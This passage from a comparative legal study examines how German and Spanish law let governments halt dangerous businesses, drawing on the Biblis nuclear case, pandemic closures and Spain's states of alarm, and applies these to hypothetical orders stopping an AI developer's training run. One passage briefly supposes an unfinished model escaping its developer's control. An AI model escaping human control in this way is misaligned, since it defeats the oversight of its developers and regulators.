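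Since 2022 the state has also been able to place an energy company under trusteeship if there is a concrete danger that it will no longer do its part in supplying the country. In March 2023 the Federal Administrative Court explained the test in a case about the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. According to the text published by the legal database Omnilex (2023), a reasonable official must be able to conclude from the facts, at the time of the decision, that a significant drop in the company's contribution to supply is sufficiently likely. The state therefore did not have to wait until petrol ran out or prove that it would, but the trusteeship must also be necessary and proportionate.

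This is a useful model for case A. The government has test results and a forecast, which the company disputes, and both the early-warning level and the court's test deal with decisions under that kind of uncertainty. A trustee could also control the developer's staff and its saved copies, which would make it harder to move the work abroad than an order against the data centre would. But the trusteeship rules apply only to critical infrastructure in the energy sector, which does not include AI developers, so Parliament would have to write a similar law for AI.

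Case B is closer to the existing act. The attacks have disrupted electricity supply and no market measure is likely to stop them, so the government could limit the use of electricity by ordinance. It could probably require large computing projects to pause while power is scarce, provided the pause saved a relevant amount of electricity and comparable customers received the same treatment.

The government might just be able to go further and ban the use of electricity for this kind of training because the model is causing the blackouts. The wording arguably allows this, since the ordinance would regulate the use of electricity to secure the supply. But the ban would apply however little electricity the developer used, even to a project running on a single solar roof. The government would then be using energy law to control what customers do with their computers, and a court could easily say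 that it should have used the law on dangerous activities instead. The argument also fails for the attacks on hospitals if these leave the energy supply intact.

### The charge of a blank enabling act

In the 1960s, critics called the economic statutes enabling acts that let the government steer the economy as it liked. They objected that the list of subjects covered nearly every branch of industry, that ordinances rather than statutes would contain the actual rules, and that the words "purposes of defence" did not require a declared emergency. They therefore considered the label "emergency laws" misleading, since the government might use the powers in peacetime.

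The 1963 bill let the economics minister issue ordinances if a state of defence existed, a foreign power had opened hostilities, or the government had decided that this was necessary to prepare the country's defence more quickly. The government as a whole could issue them without any of these conditions. Ordinances for defence purposes expired after six months unless the Bundesrat had agreed to them, but this limit stopped applying once any of the three conditions was met. The bill also contained a separate power for supply crises unrelated to defence.

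Supporters could point to the limits in the same bill, which required every ordinance to serve supply, respond to a failure of the market and stay within what was indispensable. On this view, the bill satisfied Article 80 of the Basic Law, which requires a statute to set out the content, purpose and extent of any power to issue ordinances. The government also needed some freedom, because nobody could know in 1963 which goods would run short in a war.

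In 1968, Article 80a of the Basic Law moved the decision to activate the ordinances from the government to parliament, except under the alliance clause. Section 2 of the present act contains this restriction, where the bill had contained the power for supply crises.

That settled most of the dispute about who decides and when, but it did little to narrow what the government may do afterwards. The Bavarian business association vbw writes in 2026 that the statutes rest on general clauses allowing practically any kind of intervention, limited mainly by necessity and proportionality, and that they would even permit the state to impose a fully planned economy if that were indispensable.

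The government's guidelines for national defence envisage a more modest role for the state. As quoted by vbw, they warn that sudden state intervention may hinder the economy's adjustment to a crisis, that factories often need a long time to change production, and that authorities are not equipped to run businesses on a large scale. They therefore recommend that the state mainly prioritise urgent deliveries and repairs. This is sensible, but the guidelines are not legally binding, so a company could not rely on them in court as it can on the statutory limits.

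The critics are only partly right about halt orders, because the statutes allow very broad means but only for a narrow purpose. An official could give a developer very detailed orders about how to use its chips, but only on the ground that somebody else needed them.

### Reform

The interior ministry has led several ministries in revising and standardising the ageing statutes. This work had produced some changes but was unfinished when Blomstein wrote its briefing. The firm, which has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on defence law, urges the government to speed up the work. It complains that businesses cannot predict when an emergency will begin and that authorities no longer have the detailed plans they kept during the Cold War. Its more important criticism for a technology project is that the laws barely address AI, data, software or drones.

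Some of the legislation of 2026 addresses military shortages without aiming to stop companies' work. An act in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026) of 13 February simplifies public contracts for the armed forces and shortens the review of disputes about them, which helps the state buy from willing companies. The Military Service Modernisation Act, in force since the start of the year, is meant to increase recruitment, and vbw expects employers to lose staff temporarily even without a state of tension.

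Parliament could add the missing power faster than this revision suggests. According to vbw, the "federal emergency brake" of 2021, which imposed nationwide COVID-19 restrictions, took 14 days from the first draft on 9 April to its entry into force. The Bundestag passed it under the ordinary procedure, without a state of tension or defence. The same timetable would still give a developer two weeks from the first draft to copy its model to a server abroad.

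## Halting a plant in Germany without an emergency declaration

German authorities can, and routinely do, close dangerous businesses without an emergency declaration. The Federal Immission Control Act (*Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*), the main statute on industrial pollution, obliges them to stop a plant if its operator breaks the rules and thereby puts people's health in immediate danger. They should normally also shut a plant that runs without a required licence. Under the Trade Code (*Gewerbeordnung*), they can ban an unreliable owner from trading altogether. The nuclear moratorium of 2011, the best-known industrial shutdown of recent decades, also rested on an ordinary statute, but the courts ruled against the shutdown.

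### The nuclear moratorium of 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. A few months earlier, Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition had passed a law that let German reactors run longer. On 14 March she suspended that extension and announced a safety review of all German nuclear plants. The next day, she and the premiers of five Länder announced that the seven oldest reactors would be off the grid during the planned three-month review. Biblis B in Hesse was already down for maintenance, and Brunsbüttel in the north had been offline since 2007 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2011).

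A chancellor cannot suspend an act of parliament by making an announcement at a press conference. According to another paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2011), the ministers' wording left it unclear whether they wanted to suspend an act or to stop individual reactors through ordinary nuclear supervision. The government chose supervision and relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act (*Atomgesetz*), which lets the supervisory authority act against a breach of the law or the licence, or against a condition that may endanger life, health or property through radiation. Among other things, the authority may order the operator to stop the plant temporarily.

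The supervisory authorities belong to the Länder, which apply nuclear law on behalf of the Federation. The federal environment ministry can take over the substance of a decision, but a Land ministry still has to issue the order. On 16 March the federal ministry sent the Länder a letter that gave the legal basis and the reasons. According to the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of an inquiry by Hesse's parliament, nuclear safety officials in Hesse's environment ministry had considerable doubts about the reasons but felt bound by them. The report also says that the office of Hesse's premier edited the draft order to make the federal government's responsibility clearer. One senior official later testified that he had thrown away his copy of a justice ministry note on the draft.

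On 18 March Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to stop Biblis A for three months and not to restart Biblis B during that time. It did not accuse RWE of any breach. The ministry argued that a suspicion of danger was enough to justify the order, and that under nuclear law such a suspicion existed as soon as justified uncertainty meant that damage could not be completely ruled out. It said the older reactors needed a new assessment after the events in Japan and should be taken off the grid as a matter of "utmost precaution".

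RWE shut down Biblis A the same day and told the ministry that it did not intend to seek interim relief, but on 1 April it sued. Under German law, such a lawsuit normally suspends the order until the court decides, unless the authority has declared the order immediately enforceable. Hesse had not done so before the suit and deliberately chose not to do so afterwards. The federal minister, Norbert Röttgen, considered RWE's behaviour politically significant and wanted the company to take a position of its own first. Hesse only required RWE to report any plan to restart before heating up the reactor's cooling circuit, and threatened immediate enforcement in that case. RWE never tried to restart the reactor, although it was legally free to run it for eleven of the thirteen weeks.

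### Why the Biblis order was unlawful

By the time Hesse's Higher Administrative Court in Kassel ruled on 27 February 2013, the order had long expired and parliament had permanently ended the reactors' licences. RWE could therefore only ask for a declaration that the order had been unlawful. The court agreed to hear this request because the company seriously intended to claim damages, and then found for RWE on every point.

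The simplest defect was that Hesse did not hold a hearing. An authority must normally let a company comment before issuing an order against it. Hesse wrote that a formal hearing was unnecessary because RWE already knew the order's main contents and had commented on them in the media. None of the other Länder held a hearing either. The law allows an authority to make up for a missed hearing while the case is in court, but Hesse's officials and their lawyer decided against it.

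The court also found no sufficient danger. According to *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende* (Wieland 2014), it held that the ministry's general reference to Japan was too vague to support even a suspicion of danger. The ministry would have needed concrete evidence that something had changed since it licensed this plant. A new view of how much nuclear risk is acceptable could matter to parliament and for future licences, but it did not justify stopping a reactor that complied with its existing licence.

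Under the clause, the authority "may" act, so the ministry had to consider for itself whether to stop the reactor and whether a milder measure would be enough. Instead, it referred to a decision by the federal government and the premiers, who were not responsible for the order. The court called this a complete failure to exercise discretion. The order was also disproportionate because the ministry had not weighed the order's benefits against RWE's interest in relying on a valid licence.

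The Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute long critical of nuclear power, had reached much the same conclusion about the danger two years earlier. It accepted that a suspicion can be enough, but only after a thorough assessment, which the ministries had not made for any of the seven reactors.

The energy lawyer Peter Becker thought a more careful ministry could have stopped Biblis lawfully. In an *Editorial* (Becker, 2013) for an energy law journal, he pointed out that the authorities had left out their best argument, the old reactors' weak protection against a deliberate plane crash. Experts had finished studies of this risk in 2002, with Biblis B as one of the reference plants. In 2008, in a case about a nuclear waste store at Brunsbüttel, the Federal Administrative Court had found that inadequate protection against such a crash could give rise to a suspicion of danger. The federal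 official who drafted the letter of 16 March had sharply criticised that ruling in print, and Becker speculated that he might have deliberately left the letter open to legal challenge. Becker's main point is a good one, because the studies would have given the ministry facts about the plant itself. But a court would surely have asked why the authorities had tolerated the same risk for nine years.

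On 20 December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court refused to let Hesse appeal. It considered only the defect in the hearing, which was enough on its own to make the order unlawful. As a result, no federal court has confirmed what the judges in Kassel wrote about danger and discretion, although their reasoning follows well-established principles.

Durner (2012) also turned the affair into a practice exam case. In it, the minister hears the operator and declares the shutdown immediately enforceable, but a thorough inspection has found no concrete weakness in the reactor. Because the procedure is correct, students have to address the harder question of whether the shutdown is lawful in substance.

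The procedural steps are easy for a ministry. It can call in the operator, even if only for an hour, and record the milder measures it has considered. The competent office must then make the decision itself, even if the chancellor proposed it. Establishing the facts about the particular plant within three days is much harder.

### The claims for damages

The Atomic Energy Act provides compensation, under certain conditions, if an authority revokes a licence, but not if it orders a temporary halt under section 19. The operators therefore had to rely on the state's general liability for officials who culpably break the law. But anyone seeking such damages must first try to stop the unlawful act in court, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2011) warned. According to Power Magazine, RWE was the only utility that had challenged its orders. In 2016, courts in Bonn and Hanover dismissed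 the claims of EnBW and E.ON, which had not challenged theirs.

RWE sued Hesse and the Federation for about €235 million in August 2014. Wieland thought RWE had a strong case. He argued that a ministry with trained staff must have been at least grossly negligent to make such obvious legal errors, and that only politics could explain them. He also asked whether Hesse could recover the money from its minister.

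The amount of any damages was less certain than the fault. Biblis B was due to stay in maintenance until 22 May 2011, and RWE later moved the date to mid-June, so the order may have cost the company nothing there. The inquiry's majority, from the CDU and the Greens, wanted the Federation to pay any damages because it had dictated the decision. The Social Democrats and the Left blamed Merkel and Hesse's premier and environment minister, and put the cost to Hesse so far at about €3 million. No court settled the matter, because the utilities dropped their moratorium claims as part of a wider agreement on paying for nuclear waste disposal.

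### The permanent phase-out and its price

Parliament, unlike the ministries, could end the right to operate reactors by changing the law. The 13th amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, in force from 6 August 2011, did so immediately for eight reactors and gave the other nine fixed closing dates. Parliament did not have to prove that any of them was dangerous. The Constitutional Court has held since the 1970s that the basic decision for or against nuclear power belongs to parliament alone, and Wieland concludes that parliament may also withdraw its consent if its view of the remaining risk changes.

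The utilities challenged the amendment before the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). The court treated the phase-out as a limit on the use of property, not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything from the companies. It also let Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, rely on the right to property through its German subsidiary. State-owned companies normally cannot do so, but the court made an exception for a business in Germany that belongs to another EU member state.

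The amendment did violate the right to property in two respects. A 2002 law had allotted each reactor a quantity of electricity it could still produce. Companies could transfer these quantities between plants, but the new closing dates left Vattenfall and RWE unable to use up theirs in their own reactors. Parliament also failed to compensate operators for investments they made between October 2010 and 16 March 2011, when they could still rely on the extension.

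The court gave parliament until the end of June 2018 to repair the law. Parliament passed an amendment that July, but it never took effect, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) explains, so the old violations continued. In March 2021 the government and the companies agreed on compensation of about €2.43 billion. DW reported around €1.42 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. Most of RWE's share, €860 million, was for 25.9 terawatt-hours of electricity that it could no longer produce, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, according to a summary by the federal environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium). In return, the companies ended their remaining lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration claim against Germany.

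Parliament could thus close a whole industry without proving a concrete danger, while a ministry could not lawfully stop one reactor for three months. But parliament had to compensate the companies, mainly because it had gone back on a promise to them. A company without such a promise would have a weaker claim to compensation.

### Business closures in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany closed far more businesses than in 2011, again under ordinary law. The Infection Protection Act (*Infektionsschutzgesetz*) allowed "necessary protective measures" against a disease, which Land governments could impose by ordinance. From mid-March 2020 they closed bars, cinemas, gyms and most shops, and soon afterwards restaurants and hairdressers. Supermarkets, pharmacies and other essential shops stayed open, and restaurants could sell takeaway food.

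The Länder never ordered a general closure of factories. Volkswagen and other carmakers chose to stop production that March because they lacked parts and customers. Local authorities did close individual plants that became sources of infection. In May 2020 the district of Coesfeld closed a Westfleisch slaughterhouse after an outbreak among its workers, and in June the district of Gütersloh closed the main plant of Tönnies, a competing meat company, where more than a thousand workers had caught the virus. Both districts had test results from the plant itself, whereas Hesse had lacked plant-specific evidence at Biblis.

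As the general closures continued, lawyers increasingly doubted that the phrase "protective measures" alone was a sufficient legal basis for them. In November 2020 parliament therefore added a list of permitted measures to the law. The list includes closing or restricting businesses, trades and wholesale or retail shops, which is broad enough to cover a factory. The Länder used this provision mainly against shops and services.

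The federal emergency brake, which came into force in April 2021 after just 14 days, worked differently because parliament wrote the restrictions into the statute itself. They applied automatically in any district where weekly new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days. Restaurants and leisure facilities there closed, most shops could serve customers only under strict conditions, and employers had to let office staff work from home where possible, but factories kept operating. The rules expired at the end of June.

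A closure by statute avoids the mistakes made in Hesse, because no authority has to hold a hearing or exercise discretion. It also changes the company's legal protection, because an administrative court can annul an order but only the Constitutional Court can strike down an act of parliament. On 5 May 2021 the Constitutional Court refused to suspend the brake's night-time curfew while it considered the case. On 19 November it upheld the curfew, the limits on private contacts and the school closures. The court held that where the science was uncertain, parliament could make its own forecast, provided it used the available information and reached a defensible conclusion.

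These rulings did not concern businesses. In 2022 the court also rejected a restaurant operator's complaint about the closures under the same law. It found that the interference with occupational freedom was serious but justified, partly because state aid had softened it. The court gives parliament more room to make forecasts than the Kassel court gave a ministry, although the published infection rate was also better evidence than the ministry's reference to Japan.

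Business owners who sought compensation had little success. In March 2022 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, rejected a claim by a hotel and restaurant owner in Brandenburg who had to close to guests for about two weeks in spring 2020. The Infection Protection Act compensates people whom an authority bars from work because they are or may be infected, but not healthy owners whose businesses close under a general rule. The judges also refused to award compensation under general legal principles, because the sums could be enormous and only parliament could decide how to distribute help. In May 2023 the court rejected a similar claim by a hairdresser whose salon had been shut for six weeks. Both owners had received emergency aid, which the state was not obliged to pay.

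### The general police clause

Every Land has a general clause in its police or public order law for dangers that no special statute covers. In North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, public order authorities may take the measures necessary to avert a danger to public security or order in an individual case. Public security includes life, health, property, the legal order and the functioning of state institutions. The town or district is usually in charge, and the police step in when it cannot act in time.

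"Danger" here means that the facts make harm sufficiently likely in the near future if nobody intervenes. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability needs to be, so a one-in-a-hundred chance that a gas tank explodes beside a school would probably justify closing the site, while the same chance of a blocked drain would not. If the authority has real indications of danger but is not yet sure, it may investigate and, if necessary, order a short stop in the meantime. Since 2017 Bavaria has allowed its police to act somewhat earlier, when a danger to especially important interests is only beginning to take shape. In each case the authority needs facts about the particular situation.

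The clause is a fallback, so an authority cannot use it to avoid the stricter conditions of nuclear or pollution law. It is also an uncertain basis for restricting an entire industry over a long period, because the courts expect parliament to regulate such serious interference itself. The pandemic closures raised doubts for the same reason.

The authority also has to address its order to the right person. Suppose a tanker lorry leaks petrol on a street in front of a bakery. The haulage company has to act because its driver caused the spill, and the lorry's owner has to act because the dangerous object is his. The authority may also order the baker, who did not cause the spill, to close and switch off his ovens, but only under much stricter conditions. The danger must be serious and immediate, the haulage company and the authority must both be unable to deal with it in time, and the closure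 may last no longer than necessary.

The difference also determines who pays. The haulier normally bears his own losses and often the cost of the operation, whereas the state compensates the baker. The hotel owner in Brandenburg claimed compensation under this rule, arguing that he too was a bystander. The Federal Court of Justice held that the Infection Protection Act regulated compensation conclusively, so the police law rule did not apply.

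An authority with a well-founded forecast of danger may also lawfully act against someone who only appears to be responsible for it. If a smell of gas seems to come from a workshop, the authority may close the workshop, even if the leak later proves to be next door. The owner has to obey, but he can usually claim compensation afterwards if he did not create the false impression.

### Federal powers over digital equipment

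The Federation has no general police clause of its own for private industry, but a few federal laws let its agencies ban or cut off digital devices.

In February 2017 the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla. German law forbids transmitters that look like everyday objects and can secretly record people. Anyone nearby could connect to the doll's microphone by Bluetooth. The agency had shops take it off sale and told parents to destroy it.

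The Act on the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) gives the interior ministry a broader power over critical infrastructure. The ministry can forbid operators to use certain components if they are likely to impair public security, for instance because a foreign government controls the manufacturer. In its dispute over the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE, the government preferred to negotiate. In July 2024 the mobile phone companies agreed by contract to remove both firms' components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

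The BSI can also have large internet providers redirect traffic to protect users from malicious software. In December 2024 it did this for traffic from up to 30,000 picture frames, media players and similar devices that criminals could control remotely. The devices kept running but could no longer reach the criminals' servers.

Each of these powers requires a forbidden type of device, a critical network or an attack, and none is a general power to shut down a company's computers because of what it is developing on them. Prosecutors can go further if they suspect a crime. In September 2019 police raided a data centre that hosted illegal online markets in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, and seized its servers. They acted under criminal procedure law, so they needed evidence of offences, not just a forecast of harm.

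### How quickly a court can lift an order

RWE waited almost two years for its judgment, so the urgent procedure matters more for most companies. That procedure depends on whether the order is immediately enforceable. If it is not, a lawsuit automatically suspends the order, as happened at Biblis. To prevent this, an authority must declare the order immediately enforceable and give specific written reasons why the public cannot wait. Some statutes exclude automatic suspension, including the Infection Protection Act for most of its measures.

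The company can then ask the administrative court to suspend the order. The judges roughly assess whether the order is lawful and weigh the consequences of suspending it against those of leaving it in force. They have no fixed deadline for ruling. In Westfleisch's case, the court in Münster ruled against the company within about a day of the closure in Coesfeld. In extreme cases, a court can freeze an order for a few days before it has studied the file, to prevent irreversible damage to the company.

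Challenges to ordinances, by contrast, go directly to the Land's higher administrative court. After the outbreak at Tönnies, North Rhine-Westphalia locked down the whole district of Gütersloh. A company that ran gaming arcades there challenged the lockdown, and the higher administrative court suspended it on 6 July 2020, less than two weeks after it began. The judges accepted that the government had needed a quick, blunt measure at first, but found that by July it had enough test results to distinguish between towns with many infections and towns with few.

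Less urgent cases take longer. In VGH München's *Teilstilllegung eines Abfalllagerplatzes* (2023), the operator of a waste storage site fought an order to close part of it under the Immission Control Act. The court in Regensburg gave its interim decision in March 2023, and the appeal court in Munich rejected the operator's complaint in July. It held that the lawfulness of such a shutdown generally depends on the facts at the time of the order, not on later events. An authority therefore cannot justify a hasty order with evidence it finds afterwards. If a plant has become safe since the order, its operator has to ask the authority to lift it, and can go back to court if the authority refuses.

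## Spain's states of alarm, exception and siege

Article 116 of the Spanish Constitution provides for three states of emergency, called alarm, exception and siege. The cabinet can declare a state of alarm, the mildest of the three, on its own by decree, which takes effect as soon as the official gazette (BOE) publishes it. A German government, by contrast, needs a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag to declare a state of tension or defence. Spain's states of exception and siege also require a vote in Congress, the lower house of parliament.

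For more than two years after the Constitution came into force, no government could have declared a state of alarm, exception or siege. Cruz Villalón explains that the articles on emergencies did not take effect until Organic Law 4/1981 of 1 June 1981. Organic laws need an absolute majority in Congress, and this one came a few months after the failed coup of 23 February (Presno Linera, 2020). The consolidated text in BOE's *Ley Orgánica 4/1981, de 1 de junio* (1981) shows no amendment since. The latest constitutional reform, which gave the island of Formentera its own senator, did not change the articles on emergencies either (BOE, *Reforma del apartado 3 del artículo 69 de la Constitución Española*, 2026).

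| | Alarm | Exception | Siege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Disaster, health crisis, paralysed public services or shortages | Grave disturbance of public order | Insurrection or act of force against the state |
| Who declares it | Government | Government, after Congress has authorised it | Congress, at the government's proposal |
| Majority in Congress | None at first; majority of members present for an extension | Majority of members present | Absolute majority of all members |
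| Length | 15 days, then as long as Congress authorises | Up to 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Congress decides |
| Rights that may be suspended | None | Those listed in Article 55 | The same, plus the rights of detainees |

The government may use any of the three states only if the authorities' ordinary powers cannot maintain normality, and every measure must be strictly indispensable and proportionate. While one is in force, Congress keeps sitting and nobody can dissolve it. If an election is already under way, its standing committee acts in its place. When the emergency ends, the measures lapse, apart from penalties that have become final. A developer whose training run the government had stopped could therefore resume it from a saved copy the next day, unless another law prevented it.

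### The triggers of the alarm

Article 4 of the organic law lets the government declare a state of alarm when one of four "serious alterations of normality" occurs:

- (a) catastrophes and public calamities, such as earthquakes, floods, fires or "accidents of great magnitude";
- (b) health crises, such as epidemics and serious contamination;
- (c) the paralysis of essential public services, under further conditions;
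- (d) shortages of basic necessities.

"Accidents of great magnitude" is the phrase closest to an industrial or technological danger. Spain's Constitutional Court, in *Sentencia 83/2016, de 28 de abril de 2016* (2016), summarised the triggers as including "natural or technological emergencies", so a dangerous computer system is not automatically outside the law. The difficulty in case A is that nothing has happened yet, and Article 4 applies when an alteration "occurs". The article on the state of siege applies when an insurrection "occurs or threatens to occur", so Parliament evidently chose not to include threats in the trigger for the alarm.

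A defender of the halt order could reply that an accident may occur well before it hurts anyone. If a crack opens in a dam above a town, something has plainly gone wrong even while the valley is dry, and no sensible court would make the government wait for a flood. The same reasoning might cover an unfinished model that has escaped the company's control but not yet attacked anything. It does not cover case A, where the training run is going exactly as planned and the dispute is about what it will lead to.

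In case B the attacks have begun, but trigger (c), the paralysis of essential services, fits them badly. It applies only if the guarantees in Articles 28.2 and 37.2 of the Constitution have failed. Those guarantees protect essential services during strikes and other labour disputes, and malicious software in a hospital is not a labour dispute. One of the other three situations must also exist. (The published text lacks an "and" between the two conditions, but the Constitutional Court reads it as if it were there.) The government would do better to call the attacks a public calamity under (a), or to rely on (d) if medicines or food were running out.

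### What the government may order under the alarm

Under Article 11, the government may restrict the movement of people and vehicles, temporarily requisition goods of all kinds, and oblige people to perform services. It may take control of and temporarily occupy factories, workshops and any other premises except private homes. It may also limit or ration services and basic necessities, and issue the orders needed to keep markets supplied and production going during a shortage.

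Article 11 does not mention stopping a company's work. The closest power it grants is to take control of premises and occupy them. It would be strange if officials who occupied a data centre could run its chips but not turn them off. But Article 26, which applies in a state of exception, mentions both taking control of a business and suspending its activities. If the first always included the second, parliament would hardly have needed to add it. The power to occupy is probably enough for a stop of a few days while experts examine the model. A halt of several weeks looks much more like a suspension, which parliament provided for only in the more serious state of exception, although the government took a broader view when it closed businesses under the state of alarm in 2020.

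Requisition may be more useful in Spain than in Germany, where the Federal Requisition Act covers physical objects and requires the state to need them. The Spanish law covers "all kinds of goods" and does not expressly require the state to want them for its own use. An authority could therefore take the developer's chips to keep them idle, if this was indispensable for ending the emergency. It could arguably also take the saved copies of the model, which would make it harder to continue the work abroad if officials found every copy.

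Article 11 allows limits on "the use of services or the consumption of articles of basic necessity". The phrase "of basic necessity" may describe only the articles, in which case the government could ration any service, including rented computing power. Setting a single customer's ration at zero would still be a ban, however, and the government would have to defend it as one.

Article 12 adds powers that depend on the type of emergency. In a disaster or health crisis, the authority may also take the measures set out in the ordinary rules on infectious diseases, the environment, water and forest fires. These could help against a leaking chemical plant, but none is specific to software. When services are paralysed or goods run short, the government may take control of companies and mobilise their staff, but only "to ensure their operation". In case B, a minister could use this power to put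 an electricity company's engineers to work on the damaged grid, but not to stop the developer.

If a company disobeys, the organic law merely refers to the penalties in other statutes.

### The air traffic controllers' walkout of 2010

No government declared any of the three states until December 2010, when air traffic controllers walked out. Their conflict with the authorities had grown all year. According to Aba Catoira (2011), the controllers had partly regulated themselves from 1999 until a decree-law of February 2010 returned control to AENA, the state-owned airport operator. On Friday 3 December, just before a long holiday weekend, the cabinet approved another decree changing their working conditions. Vidal Prado and Delgado Ramos recount that the controllers left their posts that afternoon and Spain's airspace closed.

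The government first tried to manage without declaring an emergency. A decree in BOE (2010) put the air force chief of staff in charge of air traffic control the same day and required him to demand the absent controllers' return. The government declared the state of alarm on Saturday. EFE's *Gobierno declara estado de alarma para resolver espera de 600.000 afectados* (2010) reported that more than 600,000 people were affected and that 28 of the 58 control centres were working again by 13:30.

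BOE's *Real Decreto 1673/2010, de 4 de diciembre* (2010) made all of AENA's controllers military personnel for 15 days. They kept their licences but took orders from the air force, and military criminal law applied if they refused. The decree forced people to work, which is the reverse of a halt order.

The government cited the triggers for paralysis of an essential service, calamities and shortages. It needed at least one of the last two because trigger (c) requires the paralysis to coincide with another trigger. However, the decree names no product that had run short, and the "public calamity" it describes is the closed airspace and its effect on travellers, so the paralysis itself was used to meet the second condition. If that is enough, the second condition adds very little when a strike is large, and a government could just as easily call the attacks in case B a calamity.

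Congress did not have to vote on the first 15 days of the alarm. It heard the government on 9 December, and on 16 December the government told the chamber that it took that session as majority support (debate record, Congreso de los Diputados, 2010). Congress authorised an extension that day to midnight on 15 January, with the conditions unchanged (resolution, Congreso de los Diputados, 2010). In the extension decree, the government stressed that it had confined the alarm to the narrow sector it considered strictly necessary (BOE, *Real Decreto 1717/2010, de 17 de diciembre*, 2010).

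The alarm lasted 43 days, 28 of them under the extension, so Congress did not treat 15 days as the limit for an extension. The controllers had begun returning on the first day, and the later weeks seem to have served mainly to prevent another walkout over Christmas. An alarm declared in response to real disruption can apparently continue because of the risk of more. This would help the government in case B if the attacks paused, but not in case A, where there is no disruption to justify declaring an alarm in the first place.

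### Judgment 83/2016: a decree with the rank of statute

A group of 327 controllers challenged the alarm and its extension in the Supreme Court, Spain's highest ordinary court. They argued that a cabinet decree ranks below a statute, so administrative judges must be able to review it. In May 2011 the Supreme Court refused to hear this part of their case. It reasoned that Congress had turned the declaration from an act of the administration into an act of parliament by extending it unchanged. The controllers then complained to the Constitutional Court that they had been denied access to justice.

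The Constitutional Court rejected the complaint on 28 April 2016, but for a broader reason that does not depend on what Congress does later. An alarm decree both records that an emergency exists and sets the law that applies while it lasts, and that law can suspend or displace ordinary statutes. A decree with this effect must have the rank of a statute, whatever its form, and administrative courts cannot review statutes. The court had already said the same in 2012 about Congress's vote to authorise an extension.

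The controllers had warned that this would prevent any judge from reviewing the decree. The Constitutional Court answered that it could review the decree as it reviews any statute. Ordinary courts can still review the orders that officials issue under the decree, and they can refer the decree to the Constitutional Court if they doubt that it is constitutional.

A company's legal options therefore depend largely on how the government drafts the halt. If the decree only empowers the interior minister to stop dangerous computing projects, and the minister then writes to the developer, the developer can challenge the letter in an ordinary court and ask the judges to refer the decree to the Constitutional Court. But if the decree itself stops all training runs above a certain size, there is no letter to challenge. Only political bodies, such as the ombudsman or a group of 50 deputies, can challenge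 the decree directly in the Constitutional Court, and the individual appeal (*amparo*) does not protect property or free enterprise. The developer would have to claim compensation, or disobey and contest the penalty.

Even people who can rely on a right that the *amparo* protects must normally exhaust the ordinary courts first. *Cuarenta años de jurisprudencia constitucional en España*, an article on the right to an effective remedy, points out that this was impossible against the alarm decree of March 2020. In Spain a cabinet can create this obstacle alone. Germany's emergency brake of 2021 also left review of the closures themselves to the Constitutional Court, but parliament had passed those rules.

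### The state of exception and Article 26

Under Article 13, the government can ask Congress to authorize a state of exception when citizens' exercise of their rights, democratic institutions, essential public services or "any other aspect of public order" are so gravely disturbed that ordinary powers cannot restore them. The request must name the rights to be suspended, the measures, the territory, the duration and the maximum fines, and Congress can amend it. If the government later wants different measures, it must ask Congress again. During the first 15 days of a state of alarm, by contrast, it can issue further decrees and only has to inform Congress.

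Article 26 contains the clearest power in Spanish emergency law to issue a halt order. The authorities may take control of industries or businesses "that may cause a disturbance of public order or contribute to it" and temporarily suspend their activities, but they must inform the ministries concerned. A second paragraph lets them provisionally close entertainment venues, bars and similar places, which suggests that the drafters had riots rather than laboratories in mind.

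The wording nevertheless fits a technology company fairly well. The company need not have broken any law or intended harm, only be one that may contribute to the disturbance. The suspension applies to the company's activities as well as its premises, so it could arguably cover the same training run in another Spanish data centre. It could hardly bind a foreign firm that continues the work abroad.

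In case B, the developer contributes to the disturbance even if someone else runs the copies, because its training run keeps making the attacks more effective. Article 13 also names essential public services, without the labour-dispute condition that makes the state of alarm awkward to apply here.

The main objection to declaring a state of exception over a software attack is that such an attack is a technological emergency and so belongs to the state of alarm. On this view, Parliament assigned each state its own kind of crisis, and the government may not choose exception merely because its powers are more convenient. But Article 13 describes the effects of a crisis without specifying its cause. Article 28 also allows for overlap between the two kinds, because it lets the government add the alarm measures when a disturbance of public order leads to or coincides with one of the situations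 in Article 4. The objection would be strong after an ordinary power cut, but it is weaker when somebody is deliberately attacking hospitals and the police cannot stop it.

Case A fails again because a state of exception requires public order to be gravely disturbed already. Article 26 covers businesses that "may" cause a disturbance, but the authorities can use it only after Congress has authorised a state of exception. If riots broke out for some other reason, they could close a gun shop that had not yet sold a weapon to the rioters, but the shop could not be their ground for declaring the emergency.

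The 60-day maximum is also short for a project that may run for months. A longer halt would require either a new declaration based on a continuing crisis or an ordinary statute.

### What a graver state adds against a company

Each step from alarm to siege expands the state's power over individuals more clearly than its power over companies. Under a state of exception, the police may detain someone for up to ten days on well-founded suspicion that they will disturb public order, and the authorities may ban strikes and demonstrations if Congress has suspended the rights concerned.

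The suspension of rights matters much less for a company, because its economic rights cannot be suspended under a state of alarm, exception or siege. The only suspendable right that employers hold as employers in BOE's *Constitución Española* (2016) is the right to take collective action in a labour dispute, under Article 37.2. A government could therefore forbid a lockout, but this would not stop a company that wants to keep working.

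The powers to search homes, intercept communications or ban meetings apply only if Congress has suspended the corresponding right. Article 26 has no such condition. It restricts freedom of enterprise without suspending it, so the developer can still argue in court that a shorter or narrower stop would have been enough. Apart from this article, a graver state adds little to the direct power the government already has over a company's business under the state of alarm.

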